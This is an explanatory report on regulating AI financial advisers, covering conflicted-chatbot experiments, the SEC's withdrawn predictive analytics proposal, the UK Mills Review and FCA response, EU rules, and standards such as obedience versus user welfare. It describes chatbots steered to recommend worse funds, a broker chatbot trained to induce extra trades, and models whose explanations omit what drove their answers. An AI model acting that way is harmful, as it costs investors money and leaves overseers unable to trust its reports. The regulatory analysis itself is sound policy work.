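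Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the notice mattered. People may also stop paying attention to such notices once they see them often. And they may resist a political argument more easily than financial advice because they already have political opinions, while someone who can't compare two fees may have little to rely on except the chatbot's advice. The obvious next experiment would repeat the two-fund choice with a notice such as "The bank earns more if you choose fund A, and it has told this chatbot to recommend fund A."

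Even a notice that worked as well as the political one would leave many investors worse off. If it halved the bank chatbot's influence in both directions, about 49% of investors would choose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one, up from 35.2% but still below the 63.7% who chose it without advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share choosing it would fall from 90.0% to about 77%, because the warning could make people doubt good advice too.

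### Checking the recommendation itself

Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely mainly on disclosure and should examine a chatbot's objectives and recommendations. They propose a "dominance screen." If two available products offer the same benefits and one never pays more than the other after costs, a firm could not recommend the worse one unless it documented something about the client that made it the better choice. Firms would also keep records of their recommendations and the alternatives they considered.

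EU rules already forbid firms from rewarding staff for recommending one investment when another would better meet the client's needs. Building on this rule, Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies to programming an AI to favor a product. In the United States, brokers can't meet their best-interest duty through disclosure alone.

They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could prompt a review, but this would be a weak warning sign because most people who received bad advice seem to have been fairly happy with it. On a five-point scale, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

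A dominance screen would be easy to run on simple products. The calculation for the two funds takes one line, and GPT-5 mini almost always got it right when nobody told it to promote one of them. But the screen would catch only the most obvious errors, such as paying more for a fund that tracks the same index. It would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a client to trade too often or buy a stock because it was in the news, since neither choice is certain to turn out worse.

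## The US proposal on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that might have stopped brokers' software from encouraging people to trade too much. The proposal used the term "predictive data analytics" for technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior, including AI. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so US firms still work under older duties, which differ for advisers and brokers.

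### The duties already in force

An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest at all times and not put its own interest first. The SEC's 2023 proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, explains how this duty applies to conflicts of interest. The adviser must either eliminate any conflict that might bias its advice, even unconsciously, or disclose it well enough for the client to give informed consent. If a conflict is too complicated for clients to understand, disclosure isn't enough and the adviser must reduce the conflict. The duty also covers robo-advisers that trade without asking the client first.

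Brokers have a narrower duty under a 2019 rule called Regulation Best Interest. When a broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest and have written policies for handling its conflicts of interest. It can deal with some conflicts by disclosing them, but it must reduce those that affect individual employees. It must also eliminate sales contests and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.

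The rule doesn't apply when a broker makes no recommendation. The broker still may not defraud customers and must follow the conduct and communication rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

Suppose a stock rises 12% in a morning, and a broker's app notifies a customer who often buys stocks that have just gone up. If the message is "You should buy this stock now," it is a recommendation, and the broker needs good reason to think the purchase suits this customer. If it is instead a watch-list alert, "This stock is up 12% today," it generally isn't a recommendation, though the customer may buy the stock either way. Since the alert is true, the broker has probably met its obligations, even if its software chose the moment when this customer was most likely to buy.

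Many messages fall between these two. Regulators consider whether a message amounts to a call to action and how closely the firm has tailored it to the customer. AI makes this harder to judge because software can choose which true facts to send each customer, and when, without changing the wording, so a compliance officer who reads only the text would see an ordinary price alert.

This gap matters most for brokers whose customers choose their own trades. In a 2021 letter that the SEC cites, Robinhood pointed out that the agency had explicitly said the best-interest rule does not apply to this kind of business.

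### What the proposal covered

The 2023 proposal would have closed the gap by applying whenever a broker or adviser used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction," whether or not the message was a recommendation. The SEC defined a covered technology as any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes." An investor interaction was almost any contact with an investor, including an advertisement, a notification or a trade that an adviser made in a client's account.

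The SEC gave many examples of what the rule would and would not cover:

| Technology | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers questions about whether to buy a stock | Yes |
| Software that studies customers' behavior and sends them selected research | Yes |
| A spreadsheet that uses past correlations to recommend a mix of assets | Yes |
| Licensed software that drafts advertisements for the firm | Yes |
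| A web page that shows an account's balance and past performance | No |
| A chatbot that only resets passwords and gives similar basic help | No |
| Software that routes customers' orders | No |

The rule would also have covered indirect use, such as a broker's employee using an AI tool to pick a stock and then emailing the idea to a customer. It would have covered a chatbot that both reset passwords and discussed stocks, because the exemption was only for interactions whose sole purpose was administrative or legal.

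The proposal would have covered a feature that encouraged customers to place more orders. It exempted order routing, so it would not have changed how a broker chose among the trading firms that pay it for orders.

### How firms would have dealt with conflicts

Firms would have had to follow three steps. The first was to look for conflicts of interest, which the SEC defined as any use of a technology that took the firm's interest into account, even as one factor among thousands. Firms would have had to test each technology before launching it, before any major change and periodically after that, but they could have chosen their own methods and schedule. For a simple spreadsheet, someone might just check whether the formulas included the firm's revenue. For a complex model, the SEC suggested comparing results with and without the factors that favored the firm. It also warned that some models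 drift over time, so firms might need to test those more often.

The firm would then have had to decide whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of investors' interests. In one of the SEC's examples, software tells customers to "hold steady" when markets are volatile, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of money from the firm. This is a conflict because the firm earns fees on the money customers keep with it. But if the main purpose of the message is to keep people from overreacting to a short-term fall, the firm could reasonably conclude that it isn't putting itself first, so the rule would have let firms profit from correcting a bias.

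If the firm's interests did come first, the last step was to promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. A robo-adviser that favored its owner's funds could have eliminated the conflict by removing the data that identified those funds, or neutralized the effect by giving enough extra weight to cost and risk-adjusted returns that the owner's interest no longer changed the recommendation. Disclosure alone would not have been enough. The one exception was for conflicts that existed only because the firm wanted people to open an account.

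The proposal would have required each firm to list its covered technologies, with the dates it launched or materially changed them, and to compare how it meant to use each one with what actually happened. Each firm would also have had to document its tests, the conflicts it found, its reasons for each decision, how it fixed any problem, and every time someone altered, overrode or switched off a covered technology. Firms would have had to review their policies at least once a year, and brokers would have had to keep the records for six years.

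### A chatbot trained to increase trading

A broker that earns $0.50 a trade might train its chatbot to write replies that lead customers to trade within the hour. The proposed rule would have covered the chatbot because it guides investment behavior and talks to customers. The broker would also have a conflict of interest because trades bring in revenue, even if the training data contains nothing about revenue.

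The broker could first test the chatbot on simulated customers. Suppose this test reveals nothing and the broker launches the chatbot. In a later test, the broker gives the chatbot to 50,000 randomly chosen customers and gives another 50,000 a version trained only to be accurate. The first group makes 24 trades a year on average and the second makes 20. The broker earns an extra $2 per customer in the first group. If each trade costs the customer $3 through the bid-ask spread, the four extra trades cost $12, or 0.12% of a $10,000 account.

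A loss that small would be hard to detect in customers' returns. If annual returns vary across customers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.19 points, which is larger than the loss. The broker could therefore truthfully report that the chatbot had no statistically significant effect on returns. A good test would measure the cost of the extra trades directly and check whether they benefited customers, such as through better diversification.

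The SEC said that a firm that could not rule out that a technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' should generally treat the conflict as one the proposal required it to fix.

The broker could eliminate the conflict by retraining the chatbot without the reward for trades. Rewarding it for time spent in the app would not eliminate the conflict if more time also meant more trades, because the SEC ruled out replacing a factor that favored the firm with a proxy for it. The broker could try to neutralize the conflict by adding a larger reward for customers' results after costs, then repeat the test to see whether the harmful extra trades had stopped. The proposal also gave firms the option of having trained staff check the advice, but that wouldn't suit a chatbot that replies to customers directly.

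Conflicts of interest can also enter a model through its training data. The SEC described a chatbot that learns from a firm's past conversations with investors and picks up the firm's habit of talking them out of their objections. Removing the reward for trades would not remove a conflict learned this way.

### The SEC's case

The SEC argued that software could spread the effects of a conflict of interest faster and further than a salesperson. One biased model could send the same bad advice through a firm's chatbot, notifications and robo-adviser, and reach many customers before anyone noticed.

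The SEC also argued that a firm might not know its software was biased. If the software used current fees for the firm's funds but old, higher fees for a rival's identical funds, it would favor the firm's funds without anyone intending it. Existing duties require firms to address the conflicts they identify, but a firm that doesn't test its software may not find any. This is a good argument for testing, and it holds whether or not disclosure works.

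Finally, the SEC argued that disclosure wouldn't protect investors. A single notice covering every way a changing model might favor the firm would be too vague to use, and a notice with every interaction would be too much to read. The SEC added that more information may not help because game-like features and notifications influence people psychologically. The experiments on conflicted chatbots partly support the SEC's argument. General notices had little effect in those experiments, although a more specific notice helped in a political setting.

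The proposal contained less evidence of actual harm. The SEC's main example was its settlement with Schwab over clients' idle cash. The SEC brought that case under existing law, so it is weak evidence that regulators needed new powers.

### Objections and replies

The SEC voted 3 to 2 to issue the proposal, with commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes New Rules With Heightened Conflict of Interest Standards* (2023). Parts of the industry had opposed new rules since 2021, when the SEC first asked for comments on how brokers and advisers use digital features to engage customers.

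One objection was that the definition of covered technology was too broad, since a rule prompted by AI would also have covered spreadsheets, which financial firms have used for decades. The SEC replied that it wanted a definition that would last as technology changed, and that simple tools would need only simple checks. A narrow definition would also have been easy to avoid, because a firm can favor its own funds with a fixed formula instead of a neural network. But firms would still have had to evaluate even a harmless spreadsheet, add it to their list and keep a record of any tests. The SEC seems to have seen this problem, because it asked whether to limit the definition to AI and predictive analytics.

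Another objection was that the rule would duplicate existing duties. Two trade groups, the Investment Adviser Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, had generally opposed new rules on digital features in 2021. The objection is strong for investment advisers, because their fiduciary duty already covers the whole relationship with a client. The SEC could reply only that the proposal added specific steps, such as testing, and no longer let advisers rely on disclosure. The objection is much weaker for brokers, who have no best-interest duty when they don't make a recommendation. The SEC considered applying the rule only to brokers' interactions without a recommendation, which would have closed the main gap with much less duplication.

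Cost was also a problem, especially for small firms. If testing and records cost $200,000 a year, a broker with a million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, while one with a thousand would pay $200. The SEC replied that firms could match their testing to the complexity of their tools. This helps a small firm that uses spreadsheets, but not one that licenses a large language model and can't inspect its training data. The SEC said that limited knowledge of a model would not excuse a firm, and that some firms might have to stop using models they couldn't evaluate.

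The SEC suggested that firms could build in features that explain a model's output. This may not work well with language models, because their explanations can omit what influenced an answer, as they did in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Comparing how customers behave when they use different versions of a chatbot is more reliable, but it requires many customers, so large brokers could comply more easily than small ones.

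The deepest disagreement was over disclosure. Robinhood had argued in its 2021 letter that conflicts have always existed in finance, and that investors can navigate them if firms disclose them adequately. On this view, a customer should be free to accept a biased tool in exchange for cheap trading. The SEC replied that investors can't meaningfully consent to a conflict they don't understand, and that existing rules sometimes require more than disclosure, as with the ban on certain sales contests. Under the proposal, firms could have kept their sources of revenue as long as their technology didn't put that revenue ahead of the customer. The proposal was still a big change, because it would have required more than disclosure for nearly all the software a firm uses to deal with customers.

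### The withdrawal

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. In its notice, also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them. If it returns to the subject, it will have to publish a new proposal. Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that it will also have to take public comments again.

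The law firm Proskauer noted that, before the withdrawal, most observers doubted that the SEC's new leadership would adopt the proposals. Another firm, Carlton Fields, linked the withdrawal to the regulatory freeze that the Trump administration ordered in January 2025.

The withdrawal removed no existing protections, because the rule had never taken effect. Advisers still have a fiduciary duty, brokers must still act in the customer's best interest when they make recommendations, and fraud is still illegal. A broker that uses AI to recommend a bad investment can still break the law. But no federal rule now requires the specific tests and records in the proposal. A notification about a rising stock also remains outside the best-interest rule if it isn't a recommendation.

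The lack of records may matter as much as the lack of a ban. If a broker never compares its chatbot with a version that isn't trained to increase trading, an examiner will struggle to tell whether the chatbot caused the extra trades.

### Where US regulators stand in late 2026

The SEC has relied on existing duties and examinations. In October 2026 the director of its investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Firms must therefore work out for themselves how a fiduciary duty written for human advisers applies to a language model.

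In July the SEC created a new position covering AI and examinations. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, suggests that the agency may be preparing to enforce its Marketing Rule more strictly. The rule governs advisers' advertising, so it could help against false claims about an AI product, but it would do little about a chatbot that makes accurate statements and still encourages too much trading.

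A new rule on AI conflicts does not seem to be a priority for the SEC. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* highlights plans on executive pay, brokers' recordkeeping and crypto. Changes to the recordkeeping rules could make it easier or harder for examiners to reconstruct what an AI system told a customer.

FINRA's existing rules also apply to AI. In a 2021 notice that the SEC cites, FINRA told brokers that hiring an outside vendor does not relieve them of their duty to supervise. A broker that builds its chatbot on another company's model is therefore responsible for overseeing the chatbot. In 2024 FINRA reminded brokers that its rules cover generative AI as they do any other tool, but it did not specify when a chatbot's answer becomes a recommendation.

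State regulators raised that question before chatbots were common. In 2021, their association asked the SEC for guidance on when digital prompts count as recommendations, and urged it to focus on how technology affects investors' behavior rather than on particular features. States can also go further than federal law. Massachusetts holds brokers to a fiduciary duty when they give advice or make recommendations, and its securities regulator used that rule against Robinhood over game-like features in the company's app. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2023, and Robinhood settled for $7.5 million in 2024.

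These duties are harder to apply to trading agents. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of such agents. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that the lawmakers raised concerns about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) connects their questions to Robinhood's new tools.

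How the duties apply depends on who provides the agent. If a registered adviser runs an agent that manages clients' accounts, the adviser's fiduciary duty covers the agent's trades. If a broker's own agent suggests a particular stock to a customer, the suggestion looks like a recommendation, and the best-interest duty should apply. Robinhood's in-app agents are a harder case, because the customer picks the model and gives the instructions, and Robinhood doesn't regard hosting them as financial advice. A regulator could answer that Robinhood built the tools, chose which models to offer and sells data that suggests what to buy.

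When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker may do no more than carry out orders. Even the 2023 proposal might not have covered that agent's advice, because the proposal applied only to technology that a broker or adviser used.

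## Rules for general-purpose chatbots and for firms outside the United States

Financial rules in other countries also apply mainly to firms that carry out certain activities. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot may not be doing any of them, even if many users ask the chatbot how to invest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) spent much of 2026 working out whether chatbots fall inside the regulatory perimeter, the line around activities that need a financial regulator's authorization.

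### One pension question, two routes

Suppose a 50-year-old in Britain has £60,000 in a personal pension and asks an AI system, "Should I move my pension into this fund?" The new fund follows the same index as the current one but charges 1.3% a year instead of 0.3%. Moving would add about £600 a year in fees, so the answer should be no.

If a UK bank's AI advice service tells a customer to buy a fund, the bank has given regulated advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. A firm needs authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give this advice, whatever technology it uses. The bank must first learn about the customer's finances and goals and check that the fund is suitable. It must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers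 and to sell products that offer fair value. The bank would struggle to justify charging a percentage point more than other funds that track the same index.

A general chatbot can give the same answer word for word, but the customer has much less protection:

| | Bank's advice service | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to check that the fund is suitable | Yes | No, on the FCA's view |
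| Consumer Duty | Yes | No |
| Complaints | To the bank, then free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation | To the company, then possibly to court |
| If the company fails | The Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 | No such scheme |

Neither the ombudsman nor the compensation scheme covers a suitable investment that does badly. General consumer law gives the chatbot's user some protection, but how well it works can depend on the context, according to a 2025 Law Commission paper that Mills cites.

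The customer would still need a regulated pension provider to make the transfer. The provider is subject to the Consumer Duty and might point out the higher fee, but it isn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

In practice, many banks would avoid answering the question. A bank's assistant can avoid giving regulated advice by offering only guidance, such as a general explanation of pension charges. Authorized firms can also offer "targeted support," recommendations designed for groups of people with similar characteristics. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering the personal help that unregulated AI platforms can give. A customer may therefore get a more detailed answer from an unregulated platform, even though it has fewer duties than a bank.

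### Whether some chatbot answers are already regulated advice

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, and thinks tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. But British law regulates activities, and it doesn't exempt a company because its product has other uses. Mills says the activity counts whether the company is "a bank, an insurer, a technology firm or even a dentist."

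The main test, set by the UK's Regulated Activities Order of 2001, is whether a company advises an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A chatbot's answer such as "Yes, move your pension into this fund" recommends a particular investment, whereas "Consider a cheap index fund" is too general to count. The test is wider for unauthorized companies than for most authorized ones. Since 2018, most authorized firms have been giving regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation, but an unauthorized company's advice can count even if it isn't tailored to the person. The chatbot's pension answer looks like advice under either version of the test.

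Its maker would have two better defenses. The first is that the law applies only to companies that carry on the activity "by way of business," which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. A company that sells subscriptions and answers investment questions all day seems to meet that description, but it could reply that its business is general software and that nobody pays it specifically for investment advice. The second is that the law excludes some advice from overseas companies, particularly when the customer approached them. Whether this would help a large American provider depends on which of its companies runs the service and from where.

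A line saying "this is not financial advice" wouldn't settle the matter, because the legal test concerns what the answer amounts to.

If this argument is right, chatbot providers could face prosecution in Britain, where giving regulated advice without authorization or an exemption is a criminal offense. A provider could apply for authorization, but it would be much quicker to make the chatbot refuse to discuss named funds. That would stop some bad recommendations, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling the 50-year-old that the new fund is too expensive.

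### The Mills Review

The board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked Sheldon Mills, a departing executive, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions. Mills is optimistic about AI advice because so few people get any other kind. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and savers keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice.

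Mills found the existing rules broadly sound when a person makes the decision and AI helps. He expects more strain on them as AI starts to prepare transactions for approval, or to act continuously within limits the user has set. But he already sees pressure on the regulatory perimeter.

His first recommendation was that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The review would cover how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary works in a conversation and how the "by way of business" test applies to a general tool. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are.

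Mills also recommended that the FCA keep monitoring how much people rely on AI and prepare ways to intervene in stages. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorization. In the longer term, he wanted the FCA to seek more direct powers under this regime and under consumer law, where the competition authority now has powers to act.

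Mills was particularly concerned about how chatbot companies will make money. If they begin to take referral fees or sell placement in their answers, a service much like regulated advice could become established before regulators oversee it. A chatbot whose owner earned a fee from one fund would have the same conflict of interest as the bank's chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, but perhaps without the bank's duties. Britain's rules on financial promotions might cover paid placement, and Mills also wanted the FCA to check whether they do.

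The other recommendations were to:

- strengthen coordination between regulators
- monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt the rules
- expand the FCA's AI Lab
- lay the foundations for AI agents that act for consumers
- build AI tools for the FCA's own supervision
- develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability.

A public advice service could matter most to investors who trade too much or overpay, because it would earn nothing from their trades or fund fees. It would still need good advice and enough users.

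Firms that already follow FCA rules welcomed the idea of a perimeter review. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, a policy adviser at PIMFA, the wealth managers' trade body, supported it as a way to keep competition fair. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioral finance company, was more skeptical that chatbots could close the advice gap. He argued that AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a real understanding of the client.

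### The FCA's response

The FCA gave its main response on October 19, in a speech by Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She announced that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*). She accepted that AI can widen access to financial information but warned that it can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). She asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their answers.

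This was a request with no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA also published examples of good and poor AI practice for regulated firms, which add no new requirements. It plans to work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on how to establish the identity and authority of agents that act on customers' behalf, and who is accountable for what those agents do.

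Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days later the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out advocating new legislation on AI. The Treasury sets the perimeter, so the FCA can't change it alone. Woodroffe's position seems to remove, at least for now, one of the three outcomes Mills had in mind for the perimeter review and to put his request for new powers on hold. The FCA can still publish guidance on when a chatbot's answer counts as advice under existing law. Guidance would help even if chatbots' answers rarely counted as advice, because neither users nor companies can be sure today.

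### What young investors believe

The case for disclaimers rests on an FCA survey from July 2026 of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* gives the main results:

- 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated.
- 32% expected compensation from the official scheme or the ombudsman if they lost out by acting on AI advice.
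- 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on AI's output.
- 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information.

With 666 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The respondents may also be keener on AI than most young investors. Two-thirds regularly used it for help with investing, compared with 36% of those aged 18 to 34 in Fidelity's study a month earlier, though the two surveys probably asked different questions. A larger FCA survey in April had a similar result. The FCA described to 5,026 consumers a case where a general-purpose AI tool gave advice about investment options, and only 40% correctly answered that they would have no formal route to recourse, EconoTimes reports.

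These surveys suggest that a useful disclaimer would say, "If this advice is wrong, you can't claim compensation." Most young investors already know that AI makes mistakes, so another warning about that would probably change little. Far fewer know that they can't take a complaint to the ombudsman. The disclaimer would correct that false belief, and it would matter most just before someone moves a pension, although it wouldn't help them tell whether the advice is wrong.

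### The case for waiting

The FCA argues that existing rules already deal with many of the risks of AI and that relying on them is the best approach to a technology that changes so quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, so a detailed rule about chatbots could be out of date before it took effect.

Regulation could also take away help that people can't get elsewhere. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, following a chatbot's advice would improve most people's finances. Someone who keeps £20,000 in cash because they can't afford an adviser may lose more from a chatbot that refuses to answer than from one that follows rules of thumb.

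The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that regulators were not doing enough about AI in finance, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient. The main danger in waiting to regulate is that chatbot companies could come to depend on referral fees, which would make later rules more expensive and give the companies a reason to fight them.

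Waiting makes more sense if the FCA uses the time to collect evidence. It could send the leading chatbots thousands of versions of the pension question, changing the fees and the customer's circumstances each time, and count how often they recommend the worse fund. It could repeat the test every few months and publish the results, and none of this requires a new law.

### The European Union

General-purpose chatbots may also fall outside the EU's rules on investment advice. The EU's main investment law, the 2014 directive MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about financial instruments. It exempts companies that give such advice in the course of another professional activity if nobody pays specifically for the advice. A chatbot company that charges one subscription for everything could try to rely on that exemption.

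A firm covered by the directive that gives advice or manages a portfolio must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk, and recommend only what is suitable. Under a 2016 regulation supplementing the directive, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment. If a client orders ordinary shares without advice, the firm generally doesn't have to check whether they are suitable, but it must still act honestly, fairly and professionally in the client's best interests.

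A 2024 amendment to the EU's market rules bans brokers from taking payment for order flow on retail clients' orders. Countries where brokers already took these payments could exempt them for domestic clients until June 30, 2026, and Germany did so. The ban has applied across the EU since that date.

The ban removes a hidden payment, but a broker that charges a commission instead still earns more when clients trade more. Clients can at least see the commission, which may deter some impulsive trades. The ban also does not cover margin lending or in-house funds.

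Payments from fund companies to the firms that sell their products have been harder to restrict. In its 2023 Retail Investment Strategy, the European Commission proposed banning them for sales made without advice. The European Parliament and the member states rejected the ban. Their provisional agreement of December 2025 instead sets tighter conditions for such payments and requires checks that products are worth their cost. Member states get time to write the changes into national law, so firms did not have to follow them in 2026. The value checks could catch something like the £60,000 pension fund, because they apply even when nobody has recommended the product.

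In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, told firms that their boards remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and that firms need controls on staff who use outside tools such as ChatGPT. In March 2025 it warned investors about relying on public AI tools, which don't have an authorized adviser's duties. The EU's AI Act does not list investment advice among its high-risk uses. It bans manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm, but an alert that leads to a few extra trades a year would probably not meet that threshold.

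### Revenue, design, advice and understanding

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for market regulators, has concentrated on the design of trading apps. Its 2025 report on digital engagement practices covers features such as notifications, rankings and game-like rewards. IOSCO recognizes that the same techniques can teach people about investing or push them to trade too often. It suggests good practices to regulators but can't impose rules on firms. In 2026 it also published a toolkit for supervising AI, though Mills notes that international bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

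These approaches act on different things, and each deals better with some trading errors than others:

| What the rule acts on | Example | A general chatbot recommends an overpriced fund | A broker's app encourages too much trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's revenue | EU ban on payment for order flow | No effect | Removes one incentive |
| The design of the tool | IOSCO's good practices; the withdrawn SEC proposal | Little effect, since both concern financial firms | Addresses the cause, if regulators make it binding |
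| The advice given | Suitability rules in Britain and the EU | Helps only if the answer counts as regulated advice | No effect without a recommendation |
| The user's understanding | The disclaimers the FCA wants; ESMA's warning | May lead the user to check the answer | Probably little effect |

Britain's Consumer Duty applies across these categories because it requires authorized firms to look at how their customers fare. A British broker that alerts customers to rising stocks would have to consider whether the alerts lead to poor outcomes, even though US rules generally don't treat such an alert as a recommendation. How well this protects customers depends on whether the FCA asks firms for the evidence.

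All of these rules are hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A company that earns the same subscription fee whatever its users buy has little reason to recommend overpriced funds, so for now the larger risk is unintentional bad advice. Referral fees would change this by giving the company a reason to steer users toward the products that pay it.

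## Judging an adviser by user requests or user welfare

The rules for AI advisers are meant to make them serve investors well, but people disagree about what that means. A trading agent obviously fails if it refuses to buy a stock its user has ordered, but it also fails if it carries out a mistaken order that the user would take back on learning the facts.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is to do what the user asks. Users often know about things that software connected to one brokerage account has no information about, such as their pension, their house or how safe their job is. Options that look reckless in that account may protect shares in the user's employer held elsewhere. The standard is also easy to check, because anyone can compare the user's instruction with the trade order, and it stops a company from deciding how much risk its customers should want. But people often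 ask for trades that leave them worse off, and an agent that always followed instructions would make those trades too.

An adviser could instead follow the user's informed preference, meaning what they would choose if they understood the facts and were not misled by a known error of judgment. Users would keep their own goals and get help only with reaching them. The adviser would tell someone who wants to track the S&P 500 about the cheaper fund, and would let someone who wants to gamble and knows the odds do so. But nobody can observe this preference directly, so the adviser has to guess it, and a company could pass off its own opinion as what the user "really" wants.

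The adviser could also be a fiduciary that puts the client first, as US investment advisers must. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that chatbots that companies design to seem like trusted advisers should have a similar duty. The best argument for such a duty is that most clients can't judge the advice they get, so they are safer with an adviser that has nothing to gain from misleading them.

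The remaining standard is to maximize measured financial outcomes, such as clients' risk-adjusted returns after costs. Measuring outcomes can reveal harm that nobody intended and users never notice, because even an honest and obedient adviser could leave its clients poorer, and only their results would show it. But returns don't show whether an investment suits what the money is for. In a rising market, an adviser would score well by putting everyone in stocks, including a couple who need a house deposit next spring.

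The standards often lead to the same advice. Under any of them, if a user asks for an S&P 500 fund without naming one, the adviser should suggest a cheap one. They lead to different advice when users insist on something that will probably hurt them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI mostly favors obedience, with some concern for informed preference. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users, but also compares it to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. The model may push back politely if a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision and refuse only when a higher-ranking rule requires it.

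These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rules. The August update clarified how models should handle false premises, which could matter when a user is certain that a fallen stock is due to recover.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI doesn't train models to follow their own idea of the good. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The company also commits to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue.

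The Model Spec's rule on revenue refers only to the revenue of OpenAI and other model providers. A broker that builds an adviser on OpenAI's model counts as a developer, and a developer's instructions outrank the customer's. In one example OpenAI approves of, a store has told its assistant not to bring up other stores, so when a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant offers to talk about the store's own. A broker's assistant could similarly discuss only the broker's funds. OpenAI forbids manipulation, but it isn't obvious that leaving out a cheaper fund would count as manipulation.

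In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic says it wants its AI model, Claude, to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean toward letting them decide. Anthropic also warns that the model's behavior may not always match these ideals.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 79% on average but did worse on the rules about regulated advice, a category that can include finance. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

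### Telling an error from an unusual preference

An adviser that does more than obey needs some way to decide that a request is a mistake. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to do this without deciding what people ought to want. Economists usually treat a person's choices as evidence of what is good for them. This breaks down when someone picks A over B in one setting and B over A in another, although A and B haven't changed. The settings might differ only in which option comes first on the screen. Slightly simplified, their rule is:

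X is better than Y for a person if, in every setting that counts, they never choose Y when they could have X.

The rule excludes choices made in a setting if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options there, for example because they overlooked a fee or misjudged the odds. A bad outcome or an observer's disapproval isn't enough to exclude them. If the remaining choices still conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options, and the adviser has no good basis for overruling the user.

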